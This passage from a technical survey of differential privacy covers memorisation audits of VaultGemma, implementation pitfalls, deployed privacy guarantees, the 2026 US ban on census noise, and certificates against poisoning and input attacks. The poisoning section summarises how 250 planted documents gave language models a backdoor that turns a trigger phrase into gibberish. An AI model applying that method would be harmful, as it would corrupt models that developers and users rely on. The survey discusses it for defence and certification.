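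Detecting that a model has seen a record is also different from extracting it. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, point out that the two kinds of audit can give different results for the same model. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted e-mail addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data and tested whether a modern membership inference method could predict which ones the models would reproduce. It scored 0.544, where 0.5 is guessing, although in other runs the same method had separated planted records from unseen ones almost perfectly.

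### Two tests of VaultGemma

Both published memorisation tests of VaultGemma measure extraction, and at first sight they contradict each other.

In *VaultGemma*, Google tested its own model on about one million passages from the training data. The team gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and compared its output with the next 50. They detected no exact copies and no near copies (those differing by at most 10%), although every Gemma model without differential privacy produced some. If the passages were a fair sample, finding none in a million means the rate is probably below 3 in a million. With roughly 12.7 billion training sequences, that could still leave tens of thousands of memorised passages.

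*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, a 2026 workshop paper by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, tested whether models could complete 14,460 passages from a public benchmark based on the Pile, a large open collection of training text. According to the paper, each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, has only one continuation there, and is not trivially repetitive. The table shows the percentage of passages each model completed.

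| Model | Exact, one try | Within 10%, one try | Exact, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1B) | 7.6 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 10.7 | 18.2 | – |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 10.9 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Gemma (7B) | 13.6 | 21.2 | – |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 passages exactly, 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2's larger size may explain some of the difference.

Both results are consistent with the guarantee, because it covers only single sequences. Google's sampling could repeat a document up to seven times, and the same text may appear in many documents. The group privacy formula shows how the guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ weakens as text is repeated. The last column gives the theorem's upper bound on the probability that a model completes a passage it could not possibly guess.

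| Sequences containing the passage | ε for the group | Highest probability of completing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00000001% |
| 7 | 14 | 0.002% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 11 | 22 | 6% |
| 12 | 24 | 46% |
| 13 | 26 | no limit |

With thirteen or more copies, the group's δ exceeds 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. With fewer copies, the guarantee is stronger than an ε of 14 suggests, at least for text that nobody could guess. If all 14,460 passages had been unguessable and appeared in seven sequences each, we would expect at most 0.3 completions under the theorem, not 1,100. So unless Google's code is faulty, most of the completed passages either appeared in more than seven sequences or were partly predictable.

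Both are likely. A model can finish a standard legal notice from having read similar ones, and Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that language models sometimes complete text they were never trained on. But they also report that VaultGemma, given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, produced the second half. No model could have guessed it, because a SHA-1 hash is a long string of random-looking characters that identifies a file. The same hash can appear on many web pages. Google's random sample would contain few such passages, while the benchmark consists of passages that its designers picked for extraction tests. Private training may therefore have removed nearly all memorisation of rare text but much less of the memorisation of common text.

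Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so the Pile is only a stand-in for it, and nobody outside the company can count how many times each passage appears in the real data. Even the number of copies in the Pile is uncertain. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses passages from what appears to be the same benchmark and describes them as occurring only once in the training set. The test also has no matching set of passages known to be absent from the training data, which is what an audit needs most. Without a false positive rate, the 7.6% cannot be turned into a lower limit on ε.

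Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. In two cases, a web search confirmed that the answer matched a real person. They stress that this doesn't prove memorisation, because they can't check whether the details were in the training data.

### Secrets that appear fifty times

Noor and colleagues did the fine-tuning themselves, so they could control how many times each secret appeared in the data. They planted 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times, and fine-tuned four small models three times each. They then prompted each model with the text that had preceded each secret.

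When trained without differential privacy, the models reproduced more of the secrets that were repeated more often. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16% of the secrets that appeared five times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared twenty times. VaultGemma reproduced 6% at twenty copies and 46% at fifty. Its private pretraining did not protect data added in later non-private training.

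With DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, the models reproduced none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts, even when a secret appeared fifty times in the training data. Ten random tries per secret also recovered none. At these settings, the theorem's group guarantee is already vacuous for a secret that appears four times, so the noise evidently protected repeated secrets far beyond what anyone has proved.

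However, the models had also learned much less. Privately fine-tuned VaultGemma scored 32.4% on a language task with three possible answers, no better than guessing, and Llama fell from 81% with clipping alone to 47%. Models that learned so little of their task had little chance to learn the secrets. Gemma 2 2B is better evidence, since it still scored 74% and leaked nothing. Noor and colleagues note that a cleverer attacker might do better. They also saw almost no difference between ε = 3, 5 and 8, so their attacks may not be sensitive enough to measure the remaining leakage.

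### Where the code departs from the proof

All of these guarantees assume that the program does what the theorem describes, but many programs choose batches differently. The theorem requires batches sampled at random, while most training software shuffles the dataset once per pass and works through it in order, because picking random examples from a dataset too large for memory used to be impractical. Researchers often train with shuffled batches but report the ε for random ones. Chua and colleagues compared the two procedures in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, and McKenna and colleagues cite that paper when they warn that the substitution invalidates the guarantee.

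Shuffling can expose an example more than random sampling does. Over one pass, random sampling leaves out Jane's example about 37% of the time and uses it more than once about 26% of the time, while shuffling always uses it exactly once. If the noise were so weak that an attacker could always spot her gradient, he would detect her example in every shuffled run but in only 63% of randomly sampled runs. Shuffling also links the steps, because an example in the third batch cannot be in the fourth, but the privacy accountant adds up the losses as if each step were a fresh draw. The ε computed for random batches therefore describes a different procedure from the one used to train a model on shuffled data. Google avoided this problem with VaultGemma by sampling randomly inside its data-loading software, and the padding this required made up less than 2% of the total batch size.

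Ordinary bugs in private training code are harder to notice than bugs in other software, because forgetting some of the noise makes the model better, while a mistake in normal training tends to make it worse. McKenna and colleagues built several precautions into their library. The clipping function passes its limit to the rest of the program, which helps prevent a mismatch between the clipping and the noise. The library also handles examples whose gradient is not a valid number, since one such example could turn the whole sum into an error value and so reveal that it was in the batch.

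Audits can catch faulty code because a lower limit on ε that exceeds the claimed value contradicts the claim. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and others used an audit to show that a published open-source implementation did not meet its stated guarantee. But audits find only large errors. Based on the CIFAR-10 results of Steinke and colleagues, a one-run audit of a program with a claimed ε of 4 and a true ε of 8 would give a lower limit of about 3.5, so the program would pass.

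An audit of this kind would also be unlikely to find the rounding flaw that Mironov discovered, because auditors usually look at a model's errors or the direction of its updates and ignore the last digits of the noise. The remedy is to draw the noise from whole numbers, which need no rounding, and to prove that the program draws it correctly. SampCert, a library written in the proof language Lean, contains programs that generate whole-number versions of Laplace and Gaussian noise, along with computer-checked proofs that they are correct.

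This reply is convincing but incomplete. A verified noise generator removes one source of error, but a training run also depends on the data loader, the clipping, the privacy accountant and code running across thousands of chips. If the loader shuffles the data when it should randomly sample it, the stated ε will be incorrect even if the noise is perfect.

### Defences without a proof

If DP-SGD protects people better than its theorem guarantees, developers might be able to give up the formal guarantee and keep more accuracy. Researchers have proposed many defences without such a guarantee. Some change the training objective so that the model treats training examples and new examples more alike, and others train the final model on another model's outputs.

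Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested five privacy defenses and found that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. This was partly because those evaluations used weak attacks and averaged over all records, which can hide the almost complete exposure of a few unusual people. Under stronger attacks aimed at the most vulnerable records, none of the five did as well as DP-SGD with so little noise that its guarantee was vacuous, which is a reason to use DP-SGD even without a meaningful guarantee.

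Noor and colleagues tested an even simpler defence, clipping each example's gradient without adding noise. It barely affected accuracy, and for Llama 3.2 1B it worked well up to ten copies of a secret. At twenty copies the model reproduced 39% of the secrets, and at fifty it reproduced all of them. Clipping made no real difference for VaultGemma at fifty copies, and for Gemma 3 1B it raised the share of secrets reproduced from 62% to 83%. Testing only Llama with few copies would have missed these failures.

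Modi and colleagues try to combine the two approaches by adding a filter to DP-SGD that repeatedly removes the most unusual examples during training. Such a filter could break the privacy guarantee if removing one person's example changed which other examples it discards. Theirs scores each example using only that example and the current model, which is already private, and they prove that the original ε still holds. They tested it on a wide range of planted pictures, including some designed to defeat it. The audited lower limit on ε fell, in many cases almost to zero, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

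They leave open two explanations. Either the filtered algorithm really leaks much less than its proven ε, or existing audits cannot detect the leak. The second is plausible because the usual canaries are outliers, which the filter removes. They also examine attacks that plant gradients, to which the filter may be vulnerable, though a company can rule these out by computing its own gradients and publishing only the final model. The filter can also harm people whose data look like outliers, such as someone with a rare disease. Modi and colleagues found that the harm to minority groups was mild only when the groups were large enough or the filter removed few examples.

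## The guarantees that deployed systems state

The US Census Bureau has used differential privacy to publish commuting patterns since 2008. Technology companies later adopted it to gather statistics from phones and to train models. The table compares the privacy guarantees of five systems, with two versions of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard.

| System | Privacy unit | ε | δ | Period covered | Who is trusted with the raw data |
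|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard English model, production | one phone | about 8.3 (calculated) | 10⁻¹⁰ (assumed) | one training run, two months | Google's server, though it receives only gradients |
| Gboard English model, new system | one phone | about 4.7 (calculated) | 10⁻¹⁰ (assumed) | one training run, three weeks | makers of the secure chips |
| Apple's emoji counts | one report | 4 | 0 | one day | nobody: the phone adds the noise |
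| Topics in Google's Recorder app | one upload | 1 | not given | one analysis | makers of the secure chips |
| Google's framework for studying chatbot use | one conversation | not given | not given | one analysis | the company running the chatbot |
| 2020 census, redistricting data on people | one person | 17.14 | 10⁻¹⁰ | one release | the Census Bureau |

The Gboard values are calculated because Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, use zero-concentrated differential privacy, a version of the definition with a single parameter, ρ. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s and sensitivity Δ, ρ is Δ²/(2s²). It converts to

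ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

for any δ, and tighter conversions take a little off. The production model has ρ = 0.641 and the new one ρ = 0.215. Google describes this as a privacy budget three times smaller, which is correct for ρ, but ε falls by less than half because it grows roughly with the square root of ρ. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed about as fast with the new model and changed its suggestions about as often.

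Much of the improvement comes from better scheduling. Under the old system, an available phone could contribute once every six days, or up to eight times in 5,000 rounds of training. The new system collects the data first and then schedules each phone's contributions. The 5,000 rounds use 6,500 contributions each, or 32.5 million in total, which 11.8 million uploads can supply without using any phone more than three times. For a ρ of 0.232, the new schedule needs a noise multiplier of 5.16, compared with 9.54 under the old one.

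The new system also changes whom people have to trust. Previously, the text stayed on the phone, but outsiders could not check what Google's server did with the gradients. Now phones upload the text itself in encrypted form, and only programs whose code appears in a public log can decrypt it. The programs run in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Anyone can inspect the code to confirm it adds the noise. But Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current chips have known weaknesses, and a successful attack on them would expose what people typed.

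*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes Google's framework for summarizing what people use chatbots for. It reports experiments rather than a system in use. A private algorithm groups similar conversations, a noisy count selects the common keywords in each group, and a language model writes a summary from the keywords alone. The last step is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. In a test, an attack designed to detect whether a sensitive conversation was in the data scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The same attack scored only 0.58 against a version with no formal privacy guarantee, so it was too weak to show much about how well either version protects privacy.

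### Why equal values of ε can mean different protection

The privacy unit accounts for some of the largest differences. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the guarantee for Recorder, a voice-recording app, as "user-level ε = 1". The technical paper on the same system, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), gives the unit as a single upload from a device. The two descriptions agree only if each person uploads once during the period. Someone whose phone sent ten uploads would have a guarantee of only ε = 10, which lets an attacker's odds rise by a factor of up to 22,000 instead of 2.7. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the server regroup uploads by person and week.

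VaultGemma guarantees an ε of 2 per sequence, so someone whose writing fills nine sequences has an ε of 18, a weaker guarantee than the census gives each person.

The strength of a guarantee also depends on the period it covers. Apple's ε of 4 for emoji applies to one report, and a phone may send one a day. Over 30 days, daily reports add up to ε = 120 for a person who always uses the same emoji. Apple removes identifiers from the reports, so an attacker would first have to work out which ones came from the same phone, but the ε of 4 does not account for this safeguard. The Gboard guarantee covers one training run, so a later model trained on the same person's typing adds to the privacy loss.

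Finally, both accuracy and privacy depend on where the noise is added. Suppose a company wants to count how many of a million phone owners use a certain feature, with ε = 1. With local noise, each phone uses randomised response, sending the wrong answer with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. The estimated total is then typically off by about 960. With central noise, the company collects the true answers and adds Laplace noise to the total, which is typically off by about 1.4. Local noise is far less accurate, but its guarantee holds even against the company. With central noise, ε limits only what people can learn from the published total, and anyone who breaks into the company's database can see the true answers.

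NIST's guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees arrange the factors in a pyramid. The parameters and the privacy unit are at the top, factors that can undermine the guarantee are in the middle, and factors such as data collection are at the bottom. Each level depends on the ones below it, so a small ε does little for privacy if the raw records are poorly protected.

The language models covered by these guarantees are small. Google has used the new Gboard system for models of up to 10 million parameters, and VaultGemma has one billion. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna et al., 2026) presents VaultGemma as proof that differential privacy works at production scale, then turns to fine-tuning on companies' own data. Its summary mentions no guarantee for Gemini, Google's flagship model.

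### The dispute over large ε

An ε of 17.14 allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 28 million. Ignoring δ, an attacker who gave a claim about Jane Smith a one-in-a-million chance of being true could become more than 96% sure of it. In *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (2021), Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia argued that the formal guarantee promises almost nothing at such values. In their view, differential privacy suits a limited number of queries with a small ε, and organisations that apply it to whole datasets or machine learning lose most of the protection while still using the name.

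Defenders reply that ε describes the worst case. For Gaussian noise, we can check how much this helps. The privacy loss (the logarithm of the factor by which an output multiplies the attacker's odds) follows a normal distribution with mean ρ and standard deviation √(2ρ). The next table applies this distribution to the person whose record has the largest possible effect, facing an attacker who knows everyone else's data and sees all the noisy results.

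| Release | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Typical factor | Factor exceeded one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, new system | 0.215 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gboard, production | 0.641 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 12 |
| 2020 census, people | 2.56 | 17.14 | 13 | 530 |

The defence works well for Gboard, where even this attacker usually learns very little despite the seemingly weak ε of 4.7. It is less convincing for the census, where the same attacker's confidence would typically rise from 50% to about 93%. Real attackers know less, and the Bureau spread its privacy budget over many tables and levels of geography, so any single table reveals much less. But that argument depends on assumptions about attackers, which differential privacy was meant to avoid.

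The second defence is that clipping and noise still help when the theorem gives no meaningful guarantee, and attack experiments on DP-SGD support this. But audits with planted records have also measured privacy loss close to the proven ε, so the bound is not just a product of pessimistic analysis. A developer who reports ε = 10 has given a reason to expect some protection, but would need to publish attack results to show how much.

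The critics' strongest point may be that the term "differentially private" applies equally to a system with ε = 0.1 and one with ε = 17, so a member of the public cannot distinguish the two by name.

### The US ban on added noise

The 2020 census also shows that people who rely on data may object to the noise even at a large ε. On 4 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. They must instead "coarsen" the figures by rounding them, grouping them or giving ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

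In the order's brief justification, the department states that its primary objective is to provide "accurate and objective information" and commits itself to balancing accuracy, confidentiality, objectivity and relevance. It then declares any use of noise inconsistent with its policies, but gives no example of a statistic that noise had spoiled. Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that a department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples. The Bureau had added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress.

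The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that the ban covers synthetic data and record swapping as well as differential privacy. The Bureau had used swapping, which exchanges details between records, for the census since 1990.

Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, an open statement that other leading researchers signed, calls the order politically motivated and accuses the department of bypassing procedures that the law requires. The statement's technical objection is that coarse totals can still give people away. It describes a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. Suppose the Bureau publishes only combined numbers of employees:

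- all beer businesses in North Bend: 17
- all beer businesses in South Bend: 28
- both breweries: 32
- both bottlers: 13
- both publicly owned businesses: 20

In this invented example, each total covers more than one business, but together the totals reveal how many people each business employs. Subtracting the bottlers' total from North Bend's gives the number of employees at the North Bend brewery minus the number at the South Bend bottler, which is 4. Those two businesses together employ 20 people, so the brewery has 12 and the bottler 8, and the other two counts follow. Rounding the totals would make this harder, but unlike differential privacy, whose losses compose, rounding has no rule for adding up what many tables reveal together.

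Data users have complained about accuracy for years. TimesDaily's *Census Bureau tables controversial privacy tool for survey* reports that in 2022 the Census Bureau paused its plan to apply differential privacy to the American Community Survey, its most comprehensive survey, after prominent researchers and demographers objected. Because these people wanted the data for their work, their objections are better evidence about the loss of accuracy than an order from political appointees.

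But many data users dislike the ban too. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data or both. John Abowd, the Census Bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening would drastically reduce the detail in the 2030 redistricting data, and that most political mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which had been about to adopt noise, is more positive. It reports that its new combination of grouping and rounding lets it publish more data.

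Census officials answered questions about the order at a statistics conference in Boston on 2 August, but accounts of the session conflict. Drawing on attendees' notes, Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that entire datasets will disappear. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the Bureau is not discontinuing any products. Both could be partly right if a product survives with fewer tables.

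Two days later, the Bureau postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey indefinitely. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, blamed the order for the delay in a September letter to the Commerce Secretary. According to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*, the Bureau published the first results at the end of October, about six weeks late, and had set no date for the results normally due in December. The long-time head of the survey left on 13 November, and some of the outlet's anonymous sources attributed her departure to clashes over the order.

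The Census Bureau plans to release a trial version of its new approach to the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish converting the American Community Survey by 2029. The order does not affect data the Bureau has already published. Outside researchers working with the Bureau's confidential records may still use noise in their papers.

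## Certificates against poisoned data and altered inputs

Differential privacy limits the influence of every training record, including any that an attacker has planted, so it limits sabotage as well as leakage. Security researchers use this idea to prove certificates, which are guarantees that a model's output stays within stated limits for every change of a given size to the training data or to the trained model's input.

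### What private training proves about planted records

Planting harmful records in training data is known as data poisoning. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derived a limit on the damage it can do. Let the harm be any score from 0 to a maximum H, such as the probability that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question. For any level a, the models whose harm exceeds a form a set of possible outputs. Changing one training record can multiply the probability of that set by at most e^ε, plus δ. Expected harm is the total of these probabilities over all levels from 0 to H, so it obeys the same limit, with δ multiplied by H. Changing k records one at a time gives

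harm after ≤ e^{kε} · harm before + H · δ(e^{kε} − 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is the group privacy formula applied to harm. When δ = 0, an attacker who wants to multiply the harm by τ must change at least ln(τ)/ε records. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) proves a similar bound for a model's confidence in a single prediction. There the privacy unit is a user, so k counts malicious participants, however many records each of them contributes.

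*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a realistic value for k. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

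Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data, including when they fine-tuned existing models. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models much harder to poison. The theorem's bound appropriately depends on the number of poisoned records rather than their percentage. But at ε = 2 and k = 250, it allows the harm to grow by a factor of e^500, or about 10^217, so the guarantee is vacuous.

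Preventing 250 poisoned records from more than doubling the probability of a failure would take an ε of ln(2)/250, or about 0.003. Developers might accept a larger factor if the failure starts out very rare. But even allowing a factor of 10,000, which would raise a one-in-a-million failure to 1%, would take an ε of about 0.04. In the worst-case formula for convex learning, the loss of accuracy grows as 1/ε, so reducing ε from 2 to 0.003 makes the loss about 700 times larger. For the web-scale example given earlier, the bound on extra error would rise from 0.003 to about 2, which guarantees nothing because the error cannot exceed 1.

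Part of the problem is that multiplying ε by k overstates the privacy loss. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) avoids this by directly calculating the loss for a whole group of planted records. Its method finds a worst-case pair of distributions for each part of the training procedure and combines the pairs numerically, as a privacy accountant does for one record.

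However, better accounting would not certify a model trained like VaultGemma against 250 planted documents. The planted documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill about 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. Even 250 sequences, each used about four times, could together move the parameters by 1,000 times the clipping limit in a shared direction. The noise in that direction adds up to only about 194 times the limit over the whole run, so no calculation can show that the noise hides the documents' effect.

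An attack may fail even where the proof does not guarantee protection. Ma and colleagues designed attacks on two simpler kinds of private learner and did less damage than their theorem allows. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments by Hong and colleagues in which DP-SGD worked as a defence. Poisoned examples tended to have unusually large gradients, which DP-SGD shrinks by clipping.

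### Voting by separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates without adding noise. Like PATE, the method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so a planted example can't move other examples to a different part and can change only one model and its vote.

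At worst, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. A prediction with a lead of g votes therefore stays the same after up to g/2 insertions or deletions, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, one vote is subtracted from g first. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. Developers can use the certificate without knowing whether their data are already poisoned. If a prediction is certified for 250 changes and an attacker has planted 250 examples, the models would have given the same answer without them.

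A prediction needs a lead of 500 votes to survive 250 planted documents, or 501 if the runner-up would win a tie. This requires at least that many models even if they all agree, and at least 1,000 if a quarter of them vote for the runner-up.

Levine and Feizi measured the effect on accuracy for handwritten digits (MNIST), the CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified answer.

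| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

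More models make a bigger lead possible, but each one trains on less data. Splitting the data this way works well for digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, a thousand models get 50 photographs each, and their predictions differ too much for the median image to have a certificate.

Pretraining a language model this way would make it much less capable. If the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the poisoning study were split among 501 models, each would get about 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. The loss would be greatest for rare knowledge, as it is under DP-SGD. A fact that appears in three documents reaches at most three of the 501 models, and the rest can outvote them.

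If a learner needs at least n examples to get a particular prediction right, the Lethal Dose Conjecture holds that no defence can protect that prediction against more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of size N. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

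The method is more practical for fine-tuning. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing among 150 software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate one-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system call a different valid tool, which is close to the maximum of 250 for 500 models. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. On a single graphics card, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel on enough hardware could remove the delay.

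These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a document planted in its pretraining data could affect every vote. The shared starting point probably also helps explain why models fine-tuned on only 100 examples each agreed so often.

Longer answers are harder to certify because changing one token can change all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the model does not produce a particular harmful phrase. They tested both on preference data, which developers use to teach models which answers people prefer, and used 20 models in each vote. With their best voting rule for stability, they could certify about the first eight tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, but only about one token against nine.

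In practice, the vote resisted more poisoning than its certificate guaranteed. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covered, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models and less than 6% of the time against the vote.

Some poisoning attacks, including the one in the 250-document study, work only when a trigger appears in the input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that partition voting also defends against these attacks if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. That assumption is reasonable for an arbitrary phrase but doubtful for an input that would mislead any model.

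*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes an ordinary training run as a system of equations and constraints, then uses a solver to search for the most damaging poisoned dataset. The method uses neither noise nor voting, and its answer is exact, but this kind of problem can become much harder to solve as the network and the number of training steps grow.

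### Removing data after training

A person may ask a company to delete her data after the company has trained a model on it. Deleting the data does not remove its influence on the model's parameters, and retraining without it may cost too much. Certified unlearning is a quicker update with a proof that, for every set of deleted records, the updated model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from one that a reference procedure trains on the remaining data. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, credit this definition to Guo and colleagues, who took the inequality from differential privacy in 2020.

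A differentially private model provides a weak form of unlearning without any update. If each record has a guarantee of ε, leaving the model unchanged after k deletions satisfies the definition of unlearning with kε. At ε = 2, ten deletions give ε = 20, which is too weak to be useful. An unlearning algorithm can give a stronger guarantee because it is given the specific records to remove.

The definition does not require accuracy. An algorithm that replaced every model with random numbers would satisfy the definition perfectly if the reference procedure did the same, so a certificate has little value unless the updated model still works.

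The theory is strongest for convex problems. Deleting a few records shifts the lowest point of the error function slightly. The algorithm estimates the new lowest point, moves the parameters there, and adds enough noise to hide the error in its estimate. A deep network's error function has many low points, and a deleted record may have affected which one training reached. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) says that all the earlier theory it cites assumes convexity, and that nobody has yet verified whether its own assumptions hold for transformers.

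For deep networks, the overview *SoK* (2026) describes noisy fine-tuning as the usual way to obtain a certificate. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues repeatedly pull the parameters back into a ball of fixed radius and add noise, then fine-tune on the remaining data. Unlike earlier methods for non-convex problems, this method does not require developers to know how sharply the gradient can change, which is hard to calculate for a modern network.

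Noise is still a problem for large models. Two models inside the ball can be as far apart as its diameter. The standard Gaussian formula requires noise of about 19 times the radius in every parameter to hide that difference in a single step at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. For a billion parameters, the total length of the noise is about 600,000 times the radius. Fine-tuning would then have to rebuild almost everything the model had learned. The method of Koloskova and colleagues hides the difference over several steps, with less noise in each.

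*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) returns to an earlier point in training, continues without the deleted data, and adds noise at the end. Its proof covers training in which every step uses the whole dataset, which is impractical for a large language model.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited these two methods and several others that have no proof for neural networks. They repeatedly trained a small image classifier with a random half of some candidate batches, unlearned those batches, and guessed from the updated model which ones it had been trained on. The lower limit on ε was about 0 for the method of Koloskova and colleagues, 81.5 for fine-tuning on the remaining data, and 79.5 for increasing the model's error on the deleted data.

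The worst result, 142.5, came from an algorithm whose proof assumes a convex error function, which the network does not have. On a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the same algorithm gave only 4.2, and increasing the error on the deleted data gave 0.17. A developer who audited an uncertified method on one task could therefore easily misjudge how it would do on another.

The gap between 0 and 142.5 exaggerates the difference between certified and uncertified methods. The audit of Koloskova and colleagues' certified method used six candidate batches, which allow only 20 ways to choose half. By the audit's formula, even an attacker who guessed right in all 100 runs could have proved an ε of only about 3.2. The audits of uncertified methods used 4,500 batches and could have proved far higher values. The certified method did well, since the attacker did no better than chance, but the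 audit could not have shown a large failure. Two of the three auditors also helped develop the certified method.

Some certified runs had a target ε as high as 100,000, so an audit result near zero must come from real forgetting or a weak attack rather than from the guarantee. *SMI* (2026) warns that failed attacks can create an illusion of forgetting. Sarmasarkar and colleagues looked for this effect on simple convex problems, where they could attack the parameters directly. In one case, the audit gave a lower limit of 2.5 for a certified ε of 10, a much smaller gap than on the neural network.

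### Treating pixels as records

The same inequality can protect a trained model against altered inputs. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2019), Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Two images are neighbours if the distance between them is below a chosen limit. The program adds noise to the image, and everything computed afterwards counts as post-processing. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) explains that the program can also add the noise at an early layer of the network.

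Suppose that, averaged over the noise, the network gives class A a probability of p_A and the runner-up p_B. Changing the image to a neighbour can lower the first to no less than (p_A − δ)/e^ε and raise the second to no more than e^ε·p_B + δ. Class A therefore stays ahead if

p_A > e^{2ε} · p_B + (1 + e^ε)δ.

With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, ε can be as high as about 1.1 if δ is tiny. The Gaussian formula then converts ε and δ into a distance. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the best choice of ε and δ, the certificate covers any change with a straight-line length up to about 0.2, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

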